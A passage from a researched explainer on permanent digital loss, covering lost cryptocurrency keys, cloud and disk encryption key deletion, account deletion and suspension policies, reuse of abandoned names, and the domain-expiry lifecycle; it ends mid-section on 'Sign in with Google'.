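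The coins that stay put may end up being more informative. Check thinks the episode could make it clearer how many are really lost, since owners who still have their keys now have a reason to move their coins. A few days is far too short to tell, and some owners won't have heard the news or will prefer not to draw attention to themselves. The test also assumes that only the owners have the keys. A transfer shows only that someone could sign, so if somebody had found a way to compute private keys from exposed public ones, the thief's transfers could look much the same on the blockchain as an owner's. Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened here.

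### The hard drive in the landfill

James Howells, an IT engineer in Newport, Wales, mined about 8,000 bitcoins (7,500 according to Roberts and Rapp in 2017) in 2009, when they were worth almost nothing. While clearing out his office in 2013, he mixed up two similar hard drives and put the one with the only copy of his key in a rubbish bag, which went to the council's landfill. At $47,500 a coin, roughly the price on 8 December 2026, the bitcoins would be worth about $380 million.

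Howells spent more than a decade asking Newport City Council to let him search for the drive. He lined up investors and offered the council a share of the proceeds. The council refused, mainly because digging up the site would breach its environmental permit. He eventually sued for access or, failing that, £495 million in compensation.

In January 2025 a High Court judge threw out the case before trial, finding that it had no realistic prospect of success. Under a 1974 law, items that people deliver to a council's waste site belong to the council. The Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal in March 2025. Later that year he turned to a plan for a new digital token notionally backed by the coins he couldn't reach.

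The ruling leaves Howells with very little chance of recovering the coins, but a judge can't establish whether the drive is still readable after more than a decade under rubbish. The council owns the drive but can't spend the coins unless it finds the drive and recovers the key. On the blockchain, Howells's coins look the same as those of an early miner who has chosen not to sell.

### QuadrigaCX's missing keys

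QuadrigaCX was a Canadian exchange, a company that held customers' coins and let them trade. Its founder, Gerald Cotten, died suddenly in India in December 2018, aged 30. His widow, Jennifer Robertson, told a court that he alone had managed the exchange's offline wallets and that she didn't know the password to his encrypted laptop. Newspapers around the world reported that his death had left a fortune in cryptocurrency out of reach.

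The blockchain was more useful here because investigators could look up the wallets' balances without the keys. Ernst & Young, the accounting firm the court had appointed to monitor the company, reported in March 2019 that the main bitcoin wallets it had identified had been essentially empty since April 2018, eight months before Cotten died.

In June 2020 the Ontario Securities Commission, the provincial financial regulator, concluded that fraud rather than lost keys had caused most of the C$169 million shortfall. Customers were owed C$215 million, and Ernst & Young had recovered C$46 million. Cotten had opened accounts under false names, credited them with dollars and coins that didn't exist, and traded against his own customers, losing about C$115 million. He lost another C$28 million gambling customers' assets on other exchanges, and spent millions more on himself. In 2023 the bankruptcy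 trustee paid creditors an initial 13% or so of their claims, which it had valued at April 2019 prices.

The one real lockout in the affair happened in February 2019, after Cotten's death, when the company accidentally sent about 103 bitcoins to offline wallets that it couldn't open. In December 2022 about 104 bitcoins left those wallets, so someone had access to coins that everyone had good reason to call lost. A representative of the creditors said that the trustee hadn't moved them, and it's still unclear who did.

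### The wallets that Parity froze

Some of the clearest evidence of permanent lockout comes from Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments in its currency, ether. In 2017 the software company Parity offered a wallet that could require approval from several owners. Each wallet was a small program that held the ether and a list of its owners. To save on fees, all the wallets ran one shared copy of the code for sending money, called a library, from a fixed address.

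Parity had published the library in July 2017 without setting an owner. On 6 November a user called devops199 called its setup function and became the owner, then called a second function that erased the code. The user posted on the developers' website that it had been an accident.

The wallets relied on code at an address that was now empty. They could still receive ether but not send it, and the owners couldn't point them to a new library because the old address was written into the wallets' code. Parity counted 587 affected wallets with 513,774 ether, worth about $150 million at the time and about $740 million at the price of $1,441 on 8 December 2026. Backing up the keys would not have helped, because owners could still produce valid signatures but the code needed to act on them was gone.

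Parity had received a warning in August, when a contributor suggested running the setup function on the library. The company saw the change as a convenience and left it for a later update.

The missing code was public, unlike a lost Bitcoin key, so Ethereum's users could have agreed to put it back. They had rewritten part of the ledger in 2016 to undo the theft from an investment fund called The DAO, although some users refused and kept the old version as a separate currency. In April 2018 a proposal called EIP-999 would have restored the code. In a non-binding vote weighted by holdings, 55% opposed it and 39% supported it. Opponents worried that it would cause another split and set a precedent for rescuing anyone with enough money at stake. The users never adopted the proposal, so the ether remains frozen.

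## What happens to encrypted data when its key is destroyed?

Parity's missing code was public, but an encryption key has to stay secret, so there may be only one copy. Destroying that copy can make a huge amount of data unreadable, because large storage systems use keys to encrypt other keys.

### Keys that encrypt other keys

Cloud storage usually has two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the files, a master key encrypts the data key, and the storage service keeps the encrypted data key next to the files. Reading a file takes three steps:

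1. The storage service sends the encrypted data key to a separate key service, which holds the master key.
2. The key service decrypts the data key and sends it back.
3. The storage service uses the data key to decrypt the file.

The master key never has to leave the key service, which handles only short keys, not the files. In an emergency, a company can shut off access to all its data by disabling one key.

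Suppose a company has 10,000 disks in the cloud, each encrypted with its own data key, and a single 256-bit (32-byte) master key encrypts all the data keys. If the company destroys the master key, the data keys still exist, but only in encrypted form, so all the disks are unreadable.

Destroying a master key makes every backup encrypted with it unreadable. AWS automatically encrypts every snapshot (a backup copy) of an encrypted disk, and every new disk that a customer creates from one. Storing snapshots in several countries protects against a fire, but not against the loss of their master key. A backup helps only if it is unencrypted or uses a different master key, and the company has to make it while it can still read the data.

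AWS normally deletes a master key only after a customer has scheduled the deletion and the waiting period has ended. The main danger is that a customer mistakenly thinks a key is no longer needed and deletes it.

### Why the damage may not show at once

An encrypted disk can keep working for weeks after its master key is deleted, as an example in AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* shows. When someone attaches the disk to a server, AWS uses the master key to decrypt the disk's data key, then keeps the data key in the server's hardware until someone detaches the disk. If an administrator deletes the master key during that time, the server can still read and write to the disk. Once the disk is detached, it cannot be attached again because AWS can no longer decrypt the data key.

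An administrator who discovers the mistake while the disk is still attached can save the files, even if the deletion is final. The server can still read them, so it can copy them to a disk that uses another key. Detaching the disk to diagnose the problem would remove the last usable copy of the data key.

### Deleting a master key at AWS

The web console gives customers several chances to notice a mistake. According to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, it shows when each key was last used and how many of the selected keys were used recently. The customer then chooses the waiting period and ticks a box to confirm. On the command line, a single command schedules the deletion.

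A key scheduled for deletion stops working almost immediately but isn't deleted for at least a week, so most things that still need it will fail while the customer can still cancel the deletion. Customers can also set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use the key during the waiting period. Neither safeguard helps with a disk that stays attached throughout, because the server doesn't need the master key until someone reattaches the disk.

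AWS can't tell customers how much data they would lose by deleting a key, because it keeps no record of what they have encrypted with it. It advises anyone who is unsure about deleting a key to disable it instead, which they can reverse at any time.

Once the waiting period ends, AWS can't restore the key, and the customer can replace it only in a few cases. For example, a customer who keeps linked copies of a key in several AWS regions can recreate a deleted replica from the primary key. AWS won't delete the primary key until all its replicas are gone, and the primary's waiting period starts only then.

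Customers who generated the key themselves and uploaded it to AWS may also be able to recover their data. If they delete only the uploaded secret, they can upload it again. If they delete the whole key, including AWS's record of it, they can still decrypt data that used a public and private key pair by creating a new key from the saved original. They can't do this with a single secret key, known as a symmetric key, because AWS ties each piece of encrypted data to both the secret and the deleted record, which nobody can recreate.

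This affects AWS disks because they use symmetric keys. A customer who kept the key's original 32 bytes in a safe could reasonably think they had a backup, and discover only after the deletion that they didn't.

Once someone schedules a key pair for deletion, data encrypted with its public key can't be read, but people may go on encrypting data with that key. They do this on their own computers, so AWS's logs and alarms can't detect it. All of that data becomes readable again if the customer cancels the deletion in time. Otherwise, the loss keeps growing for as long as anyone uses the public key. AWS's logs do show whether someone has downloaded the public key, so customers should check them before scheduling a deletion.

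### Google Cloud and Azure

Google's cloud service also has a default waiting period of 30 days, during which customers can restore the key. According to Google Cloud, they can choose a period from 24 hours to 120 days, but only when they create the key. At AWS, the person who schedules the deletion also chooses the waiting period, unless an administrator has set a minimum. Google's approach seems better, because someone who deletes a key by mistake can't also shorten the time for restoring it.

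Administrators should check how long each key can be restored before its destruction becomes final. The main text of Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* gives 30 days as the default, but comments in its sample code refer to restoring a key within 24 hours. If the comments date from an older default, some old keys may still have the shorter period.

Google recommends that customers look up which resources use a key, turn on logging, disable the key and watch for errors before they destroy it. If a job runs once a quarter, the key should stay disabled until that job has finished successfully. Google acknowledges that even these steps can't guarantee that nobody needs the key.

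After the waiting period, the key material can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days, but the customer can't get it back. During that time, Google's policy may be the only barrier to recovery. Once the material is gone, nobody has the key unless the customer uploaded their own and kept the original. As at AWS, those customers may be able to import it again.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, stores keys in "key vaults" and has a feature called soft delete. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* compares it to a recycle bin. A deleted key stays recoverable for 90 days by default. Customers can choose a period of 7 to 90 days when they create the vault, but can't change it later or turn soft delete off.

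Someone with the right permission can, however, "purge" a deleted key before the retention period ends, which destroys it immediately. A setting called purge protection prevents this. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview*, the setting is off by default, although Microsoft recommends it for encryption keys, and most Azure services that work with key vaults require it. Without it, the 90-day period protects against a single mistaken deletion but not against someone who then purges the key, whether by mistake or out of malice.

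| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default waiting period | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Possible range | 7 to 30 days | 1 to 120 days (can be zero for keys that only accept uploaded material) | 7 to 90 days |
| When the customer sets it | When scheduling the deletion | When creating the key | When creating the vault |
| Can someone destroy the key sooner? | Not in under 7 days | Not before the set period ends | Yes, unless purge protection is on |

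### Destroying a key on purpose

Sometimes people destroy a key on purpose to make data unreadable. A company that sells its old disks or leaves a cloud service, for example, wants to be sure that nobody can read what it stored there. It can destroy the key and leave the encrypted data in place, which is called cryptographic erasure.

The current US guidance is the second revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which replaced the 2014 version. In the July 2025 public draft, NIST explains that cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the disk is. Overwriting takes much longer and can miss data on flash drives, which have spare storage that the owner can't reach. For cloud storage, destroying the key may be the only practical method, because customers have no access to the physical disks.

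The method works only if all the sensitive data was encrypted before it reached the disk, because switching encryption on later can leave older, readable copies behind. The owner must also destroy every copy of the key, including backups and any copy that someone else holds for safekeeping. The final version requires cryptography with a strength of at least 128 bits, according to BitRaser, which sells erasure software.

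Leftover copies of a deleted key are easy to overlook. Some AWS customers keep their master keys in a dedicated group of hardware devices. When they delete a key, AWS tries to remove it from the devices but not from the devices' backups. Customers have to find and delete those themselves.

Suhler (2024), in slides for the storage industry association SNIA, described drives that can encrypt each person's files under a different key. The drive's owner could then erase one person's data by destroying that person's key, leaving everyone else's data intact.

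The same command can delete a key to erase data on purpose or by mistake. Either way, the loss is permanent if no other copy of the key exists. A forgotten backup would let someone who deleted the key by mistake recover the data, but it would also make a deliberate erasure fail. Even experts have such accidents. In 2025, an association of cryptographers couldn't count the votes in its own election because a trustee had lost part of the key.

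Destroying the key leaves the encrypted data in place, so the data stays unreadable only as long as the encryption is secure. Someone who finds a way to break it 20 years from now could read any copies that still exist. An organisation with very sensitive data therefore has good reason to physically destroy its disks as well, if it can.

### Recovery keys on Windows

Personal computers encrypt their disks too, often without the owner asking for it. Windows uses BitLocker, which normally relies on a chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM releases the key at startup if the hardware and startup software appear unchanged, so most users never type a password for the disk itself.

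If the check fails, Windows asks for the recovery key, a 48-digit number. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists many possible causes:

- a new motherboard, or a drive that someone has moved to another computer
- an update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer
- changes to the disk's partitions or to the order in which the computer looks for something to start from
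- clearing or disabling the TPM
- entering the wrong PIN too many times
- docking or undocking a laptop

People can therefore be locked out even if they remember their Windows password, because it doesn't unlock the disk. Suspending BitLocker before a planned repair or update avoids the problem. The disk stays encrypted during the suspension, and BitLocker adjusts to the new configuration when protection resumes.

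Someone without the recovery key can try to undo the change that triggered the request for it, for instance by putting the drive back in its old computer. If that fails, the only option is to reset the computer, which removes all the files. Microsoft says its support staff cannot provide or recreate a lost recovery key.

Home users can save the key to their Microsoft account or a USB drive, or print it. Organisations usually store their employees' keys in a central directory, and they can prevent BitLocker from starting until the key is stored there. Active Directory, one of Microsoft's directories, keeps all of a computer's old recovery keys until someone deletes the computer's entry. An administrator who removes entries for retired machines could easily delete the only keys to disks that someone still needs.

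### Automatic encryption

Windows can also turn on BitLocker automatically through a feature called device encryption. Windows 11 version 24H2, released in 2024, dropped several of the hardware requirements, so many more computers now qualify. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 24H2 turns on device encryption by default* (2024) reports that automatic encryption applies to fresh installations, not to upgrades from an earlier version.

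Automatic encryption has a safeguard against unsaved keys. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker overview*, Windows first encrypts the disk with an unprotected "clear key", so anyone with the disk can still read it. When the owner signs in with a Microsoft account, Windows uploads a recovery key to the account, sets up the TPM and removes the clear key. If the computer has only local accounts, which exist on that machine alone, the disk stays unprotected. Automatic encryption then can't lock the owner out, but a thief could read the files.

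A saved key helps only someone who can find it and sign in to the account that holds it. That account may belong to a relative who set up the computer, or the owner may have several accounts and not remember which one they used. In Windows 11 version 24H2, Microsoft added a hint on the recovery screen showing which Microsoft account has the key.

Automatic encryption has probably made it less common for people to have an encrypted disk without a saved key, but it has also encrypted many people's disks without their knowledge. When a computer with an unencrypted drive breaks down, a repair shop can often take out the drive and copy the files. If the drive is encrypted, the shop also needs the recovery key, which the owner may not know exists.

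### Recovery keys on Macs

Apple's equivalent is FileVault. The login password normally unlocks the disk, and the recovery key is mainly for people who have forgotten that password. Apple's *Protect data on your Mac with FileVault* warns that if someone has neither, their files are "lost forever".

Apple has recently changed who gets FileVault and where the key goes. In macOS 26, released in 2025, FileVault turns on automatically if the user signs in to an Apple Account during setup, according to TidBITS's *macOS 26 Tahoe Pushes FileVault Use* (2025). People who set up only a local account can choose to turn on FileVault and write down the key.

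Before macOS 26, users could store the recovery key with Apple in their iCloud account, where Apple might have been able to read it. The key now goes into iCloud Keychain, an end-to-end encrypted store for passwords. heise online's *BitLocker access for authorities* says Apple can't read the keys there, so it can't hand them to the police. *FileVault keys can’t be escrowed in iCloud anymore* (Fleishman, 2026) reports that users of the old arrangement have to switch as of version 26.4.

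The change makes keys safer from thieves and governments, but it gives users more responsibility for keeping them. Users can see the key in the Passwords app, including on an iPhone or iPad that uses the same Apple Account. Someone who has only the Mac can't open the app while the Mac is locked, so a paper copy is much more important for them. Apple advises against keeping that copy next to the computer.

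### How often people are locked out

Nobody seems to know how often people lose their files this way. Microsoft's and Apple's help pages on recovery keys give no figures, and the individual cases on their support forums can't be used to calculate a rate. In *Bitlocker key is not appearing on Microsoft account* (2026), someone helping a Windows user reported in February that neither of her accounts had the key and that she had no current backup. A Mac user wrote in *MacBook locked after update* that FileVault had turned itself on without showing them a key.

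These posts show that some people end up without a key despite the automatic copies, or at least believe they have. Some may have a key in an account they have forgotten. People who find their key quickly also have no reason to post, so forums overrepresent unsolved problems. Microsoft could probably count how often people look up recovery keys in their accounts, but that would only count successful recoveries. Someone who gives up and resets the computer may leave no record of what they lost.

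## What is lost when an account is deleted, closed or suspended?

Many people keep the only recovery key for their computer in an online account, which may also hold their photos, email and purchases. They can lose all of this if they delete the account, if they don't use it for a year or two, or if the provider closes it against their will. Providers usually allow some time to recover the account, but how much varies.

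### From deletion request to expired backups

Providers generally delete an account in stages:

1. The provider deactivates the account, so the holder can no longer use it.
2. A waiting period begins, during which the holder can return and find everything in place.
3. The provider removes the data from its live systems.
4. The last backups expire, sometimes months later.
5. Some providers then let someone else register the name.

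Apple keeps an account active while it verifies a deletion request, which takes up to seven days according to *Delete or De-activate Apple ID iCloud account*, a user's summary of Apple's instructions. The holder can cancel during that time by phoning support with an access code. A reply in *I was delet Account 11/11/2025 I was Reactivated Account* (2025), a thread on Apple's forum, quotes the company's warning that it can't reopen the account or restore the data afterwards.

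When an account is deleted, GitHub, where programmers store and share code, also deletes its repositories (project folders). ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which GitHub promises "a reasonable effort" to give former account owners a copy of their contents if they ask within 90 days. Microsoft and AWS let customers reopen the account itself.

| Provider | Time to change one's mind | What the holder has to do |
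|---|---|---|
| Google | Often up to a month, not guaranteed | Pass the account-recovery checks |
| Microsoft | 30 or 60 days | Sign in and enter a security code |
| Apple | While Apple processes the request | Phone support with the access code |
| GitHub | None promised for the account; 90 days to request a copy of the contents | Ask GitHub for the copy |
| AWS | 90 days | Contact support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of closing |

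AWS allows 90 days to reopen a closed account, but a customer who owes money has only 30 days to pay, and a domain name registered through AWS may not last the full 90 days. AWS sends daily emails for up to five days after the closure and then suspends the domain. Depending on the registrar, AWS then either deletes the domain within 30 days or hands it back to the registrar. A company that reopens its account on day 60 could therefore recover its servers but find that its domain is gone.

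Apple also offers temporary deactivation to people who may want to come back, but choosing this more cautious option can still lead to permanent loss. A reply to Davidah94's question *How do I reactivate my inactive Apple Account?* (2025) quotes Apple's rule that it can't reactivate the account if the holder loses the access code.

### Accounts that nobody uses

Before Google deletes a personal account for two years of inactivity, it sends warnings to the account and to the recovery email address, if there is one. Someone who has forgotten the account's password can read only the warnings sent to the recovery address. Microsoft (2019) also requires people to sign in at least once every two years. Under its *Welcome to iCloud* terms, Apple can close an iCloud account after one year of inactivity, with 30 days' notice by email.

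Microsoft also applies the two-year limit to locked accounts, so a person who is locked out and puts off dealing with it will eventually have no account to recover.

Some accounts are exempt from deletion for inactivity. Google counts an account as active if the holder has ever used it to buy a digital item such as a book or film, so one cheap e-book should be enough to protect it, though individual Google products can still delete data under their own inactivity rules. Google and Microsoft also keep an account open if it has an unspent gift-card balance or is used to manage a child's account.

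### Can't or won't?

A provider that still has the data can make exceptions to its policy. Google, for instance, sometimes releases the contents of a dead person's account to people who never had the password, when it is satisfied with the evidence.

Proving ownership to the provider is the hard part. Microsoft doesn't allow its support agents to send password-reset links or change account details. This prevents thieves from talking an agent into handing over an account, but it also prevents real owners from getting theirs back through an agent, however good their documents are.

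Apple says it can't help users in two situations. The first involves Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to backups, photos and other files. If users lose every means of decrypting this data, Apple is technically unable to read it. The second involves physical security keys, small devices needed to sign in. Apple warns that anyone who loses all their security keys and all their trusted devices will lose the account permanently. This looks more like a policy than a technical limit, at least for data that Apple can decrypt, because security keys only control who may sign in. It may still be a good policy, since people who buy security keys presumably want an account that nobody can enter without one.

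### The gift card that closed an Apple account

Suspension is worse than deletion in one respect, because the holder cannot prepare for it. In December 2025 Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian developer who has written more than 20 books about programming for Apple devices, lost access to an account he had held for about 25 years. According to Buttfield-Addison (2025), he had tried to redeem a $500 Apple gift card from a major retailer to pay for his online storage. The code failed, and the retailer agreed to replace the card. Soon afterwards Apple locked his account and notified him that it was "closed in accordance with the Apple Media Services Terms and Conditions".

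Apple's staff told the account holder that the block affected only media and services, but his devices also signed him out of iMessage, and he could neither sign back in nor sign out of iCloud. He couldn't download the terabytes of family photos he had stored online. He had backups, but he valued the affected hardware at more than $30,000, and much of it was of little use without the account.

Support staff wouldn't tell him the reason and said that escalating the case wouldn't change the outcome. Most of the official ways to send Apple documents required him to sign in with the locked account. One employee suggested that he go to Apple's Sydney office and plead his case. A senior adviser told him to open a new account, but he was afraid Apple would link it to the old one and close that too. His fear was reasonable, because other companies do this. In the forum thread *How to open my terminated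 AWS account*, a customer quotes an email from AWS closing an account because it was related to others AWS had closed before.

He published his complaint on about 13 December, and the technology press picked it up. Someone from Apple's executive relations team contacted him the next day, and on 18 December told him the problem was fixed. The card had apparently been redeemed already, which suggests somebody had tampered with it before he bought it.

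The cause of the block is still not entirely clear. heise online's *Apple account blocked* refers to repeated failed attempts to enter the code, while Buttfield-Addison describes only one. TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Saga Ends Well, but Risks Remain* (2025) mentions former Apple support advisers who suspected that a single redemption was not the whole cause, though Apple hasn't said so publicly.

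We also don't know how common such cases are. TidBITS searched Apple's support forum for "gift card disabled" and found over a thousand discussions, but such a search also picks up people with different problems. It seems fairly certain that publicity helped. Buttfield-Addison had friends inside Apple and a story that journalists wanted, and even his friends' efforts failed until the story became public. An ordinary customer with the same faulty card would have had to rely on Apple's standard form for requesting access, and Apple may deny the request. In May 2026, TidBITS's *Gift Card Scam Funnels Millions in Apple Devices through New Hampshire Warehouses* (2026) still advised readers not to add physical gift cards to their accounts.

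### Rights of appeal in the EU

Australian regulators told Buttfield-Addison little in those five days because they take months to allocate a case. Users in the European Union have stronger rights, mainly under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024.

The act requires companies that store users' information to give specific reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or content that breaks their terms. Online platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months after the decision, and they can't leave the answer entirely to software. A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to reach a non-binding decision.

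These rights might have been little help to someone in Buttfield-Addison's position. They cover decisions about information the user provided, and it's doubtful whether a bad gift-card code counts. The complaint rules apply to platforms that spread information to the public, such as social networks and app stores, so they generally don't cover private email or file storage. Most small companies are exempt. The act also doesn't expressly require a platform to keep the account's data while a complaint is pending, so a user could win after five months and get back an empty account.

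The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, may be more useful for rescuing files. It entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, even if their account is suspended. However, the company can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts, and it can only hand over what it hasn't deleted.

### Purchases, logins and authority

Much of an account's value isn't data, so backups can't protect it. Google warns that deleting an account ends access to the films, games, books and subscriptions bought with it. Terms.Law, a legal commentary site, explains that buying a film or album from Apple gives the customer a personal licence. Closing an Apple account also ends access to purchases, except for copies the customer already downloaded and backed up.

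Deleting an account can also make devices unusable. A reply in *How can I delete my Apple ID and all associated content* (2026) quotes Apple's advice to sign out of every device before deleting an account. Once the account is deleted, the owner can't turn off Activation Lock, an anti-theft feature that ties the device to the account. Apple will consider removing the lock for someone with proof of purchase.

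Many people also use a Google or Apple account to sign in to other companies' services. If they lose that account, they need a separate way back into each service. Other people depend on an account when its holder is an administrator. GitHub's *Personal account reference* tells anyone who is the only owner of an organisation (a shared account for a team) to transfer ownership or delete the organisation before leaving. An owner who leaves by choice can do this, but if the provider suspends the sole owner without notice, nobody can make the transfer.

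The holder also loses evidence. An email address that someone has used for 20 years is good proof of who they are, because they can answer messages sent to it. Once the account is gone, they have to persuade people in some other way that they used to write from it. Google also points out that someone who deletes a hacked account can no longer use its Security Checkup to see what the intruder did.

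### When a stranger gets the old name

The final stage of deletion, releasing the account's name for reuse, can harm people who never had an account with the provider. People and programs keep using the old name and cannot easily tell that it has a new holder.

Phone numbers are the most familiar example. In 2021 Kevin Lee and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, sampled 259 numbers that two large US carriers were offering to new customers. Of these, 171 were still linked to accounts at popular websites, and whoever got the number might have been able to reset the password by text message. For 100 of the numbers, leaked login details from a previous holder were also available online. Lee and Narayanan didn't take over any accounts, so these figures measure opportunities for theft, not actual thefts. The figures are also five years old, and some sites now rely less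 on text messages.

Deleting an account on a code-hosting site can also endanger people who use its code. Programs often download parts of their code automatically from an address that contains the author's username. If the author deletes the account, a stranger can register the username, create a repository with the same name and supply different code. In 2023 the security company Aqua examined 1.25 million GitHub repositories and found that 36,983, almost 3%, were open to this attack, though most presumably had few users. Such an attack took place in May 2022, when somebody registered the abandoned username behind phpass, a PHP package for handling passwords, and altered the code to collect cloud credentials from the computers that ran it.

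GitHub makes a deleted username available to anyone after 90 days, but it permanently retires the name of any repository that people copied more than 100 times in the week before the deletion. It also retires the names of public container images (ready-to-run software packages) with more than 5,000 downloads. This is a sensible compromise, though the weekly count of copies can miss important projects. The security company VulnCheck noted in 2023 that programmers using the language Go mostly download code from a central mirror, so they may rarely copy a widely used project directly from GitHub.

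Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, keeps files in "buckets", and when a customer deleted a bucket, anyone else could create a new one with the same name. The security company watchTowr reported in February 2025 that it had registered about 150 abandoned bucket names for a little over $400. Over two months, it received more than 8 million requests for files, including software updates, from government and military networks, banks and large companies. An attacker could have responded with malicious software. watchTowr only recorded the requests, and Amazon then made the names unavailable. The requests don't show how many of the computers would have run the files they received, since some programs check a digital signature first.

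Refusing to reassign names prevents all of this. Google doesn't reassign Gmail addresses, and AWS never reuses the ID number of a closed account, though it treated bucket names differently. The policy also inconveniences honest users. An email address that was registered to an AWS account when it closed can't become the main address of another AWS account, even for the same person, so AWS recommends changing it before closing the account. Google, by contrast, lets people who remove Gmail but keep the rest of their Google Account get the old address back later, though Gmail deletes the messages after 30 days.

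Domain names are the most important identifiers that providers routinely pass on.

### How Google Cloud deleted UniSuper's systems

Waiting periods protect customers from their own mistakes, but they may not protect them from the provider's. In 2024, the Australian pension fund UniSuper had more than 600,000 members and about A$125 billion in savings. In early May, its members lost access to their accounts because Google Cloud had deleted the fund's private cloud, a set of servers reserved for UniSuper that ran many of its systems. The members' money was safe, but it took about a week to restore their access and longer to restore everything else.

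Google Cloud explained the cause later that month. In early 2023, its staff had set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The software defaulted to a one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. Nobody noticed, and the system deleted the private cloud a year later.

UniSuper would normally have had time to object. Google Cloud may allow a recovery period of up to 30 days when a customer closes an account, and customers who request a deletion of this kind get a warning first. UniSuper hadn't requested one, and the software sent no notice because it treated the deletion as the scheduled end of a contract. The deletion had in effect been pending for a year without UniSuper or Google knowing.

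UniSuper kept duplicates of its systems in two locations, a common precaution against events such as a data centre fire. Both copies belonged to the same subscription, so both disappeared. The fund recovered using backups held outside that subscription. In their first joint statement, UniSuper and Google credited backups with another provider. Google later emphasised backups in its own separate storage service, in the same region as the deleted servers, along with another company's backup software. The accounts are compatible, but they give different impressions of how much the second provider mattered. Either way, the backups survived because the command that deleted the servers didn't apply to them, regardless of how far away they were.

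## What happens when a domain name lapses and someone else registers it?

UniSuper lost its servers because nobody noticed that a one-year term had run out. Every domain name registration also has a fixed term. The holder rents the name through a registrar, for up to ten years at a time with most generic endings, and loses it if the payments stop. People miss renewals because a bank card expires, the employee who handled renewals leaves, or an AI agent assigned to renew the name fails to do it.

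### From expiry to release

For generic endings such as .com, ICANN requires registrars to warn the holder about a month before expiry, about a week before, and, if nobody has renewed the name, again within five days after expiry. The last warning may never arrive if the holder's only contact address is at the expired domain, because the registrar may already have cut off that domain's email. ICANN therefore recommends giving the registrar a second address at a different domain.

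For at least the last eight days in which the holder can renew, the registrar must disconnect the name from its website and mail servers, as far as the registry allows. If the registrar deletes the name less than eight days after expiry, the disconnection starts at expiry. The outage is deliberate, because it is much harder to miss than an email. The registrar must restore service promptly once the holder pays.

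The registrar mostly determines how long the holder has to renew an expired name. According to Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle*, the registry automatically renews a generic domain name on the day it expires, and a 45-day grace period follows. The registrar can end this period early by deleting the name.

Deletion starts the 30-day redemption period. The registry switches the name off completely and blocks transfers, and the registrar can charge extra to restore it. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) puts the usual price at $70 to more than $200. A five-day stage called pending deletion follows, in which nobody can restore the name. Anyone can then register it.

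The table shows the longest and shortest versions for a name that expires on 1 October.

| Stage | Registrar waits the full 45 days | Registrar deletes at once | What the old holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period | 1 October to 15 November | None | Renew, usually at the normal price |
| Redemption | 15 November to 15 December | 1 to 31 October | Restore the name for a higher fee |
| Pending deletion | 15 to 20 December | 31 October to 5 November | Nothing |
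| Open registration | From 20 December | From 5 November | Try to register it before anyone else does |

Country endings, such as .uk or .de, follow their own rules, and some have a shorter redemption period or none. A company that holds the same name under several endings could lose one while it still has weeks to recover the others.

### Automated buyers

The old holder is unlikely to be the first to register the name when it is released. Specialised companies track names that are about to become available and try to register them automatically, often for customers who have ordered in advance, so a popular name can have a new holder almost immediately. If several customers want the same name, the company auctions it.

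The security company Infoblox reported in August 2026 that people were re-registering about 65,000 lapsed names a day, roughly a fifth of all new registrations it observed. Most buyers probably have no interest in the old holder's accounts. Many are investors who hope to resell the name or earn money from its remaining visitors, and some are security researchers trying to keep it away from criminals. Infoblox couldn't determine how many names each kind of buyer registered.

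Infoblox once missed the renewal of a domain it used internally. The new owner asked for $40,000 to give it back. Infoblox declined, and the asking price has since risen to more than $52,000.

### When the loss becomes final

The right to restore a name that goes through every stage ends with the redemption period. It can end earlier if the registrar sells the name, because the 30 days of redemption follow only a deletion. Some registrars auction expired names during the grace period and transfer them directly to the buyer. *Dead Domains, Living Data*, a 2026 study of mobile apps by Hortea, Girish and colleagues, reports that GoDaddy, for example, can put a name up for auction on day 26, although the old holder can still get it back until day 41. Whether a holder gets the full 75 days therefore depends partly on the registrar's terms.

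Legal action works best before the name is deleted. ICANN (2015) told registrars they must cancel an unrenewed registration unless there are extenuating circumstances, such as a court order or a pending case under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP).

The UDRP is also the main way to recover a name after someone else has registered it. It's cheaper than going to court, but the former holder has to prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark they have rights in, that the new holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the new holder registered and used it in bad faith. Having held the name for 20 years isn't enough. A bank whose old domain now hosts a copy of its login page has a strong case, but a family that used its surname for email probably has none, especially if the new holder shares the surname. For most people the remaining option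 is to buy the name back, if the new holder will sell.

### What passes to the new holder

Whoever registers a domain decides where its web traffic and email go. Old messages stay with the previous mail provider, and the former holder can often still read them there. All new mail goes to the new holder, who can also create any address at the domain, including those of employees who left years ago.

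The new owner of a lapsed domain can receive mail sent to its addresses, including password resets for any account tied to them. Such a reset doesn't look obviously suspicious, because the website sent the link to the address on file and someone with access to that mailbox used it.

The new registrant, rather than the former holder, can then reset the passwords for accounts that use an email address at that domain. A second factor, such as a code from a phone app, stops this kind of takeover unless the website will waive it for someone who controls the email address.

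People can avoid some of the damage even after they can no longer recover the name. If the name goes through deletion, at least 35 days pass between expiry and open registration, and people who are still signed in to their accounts can use that time to replace the old email address. They need to remember every account that uses it, though, and a company that has gone out of business may have nobody left to do the work.

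### "Sign in with Google"

Failed companies are a particular problem because their employees often signed in to outside services through the company's Google accounts, without separate passwords. When someone clicks "Sign in with Google", Google sends the service information including their email address, their company's domain and an account number called "sub". Google says this number never changes and is never given to another account.

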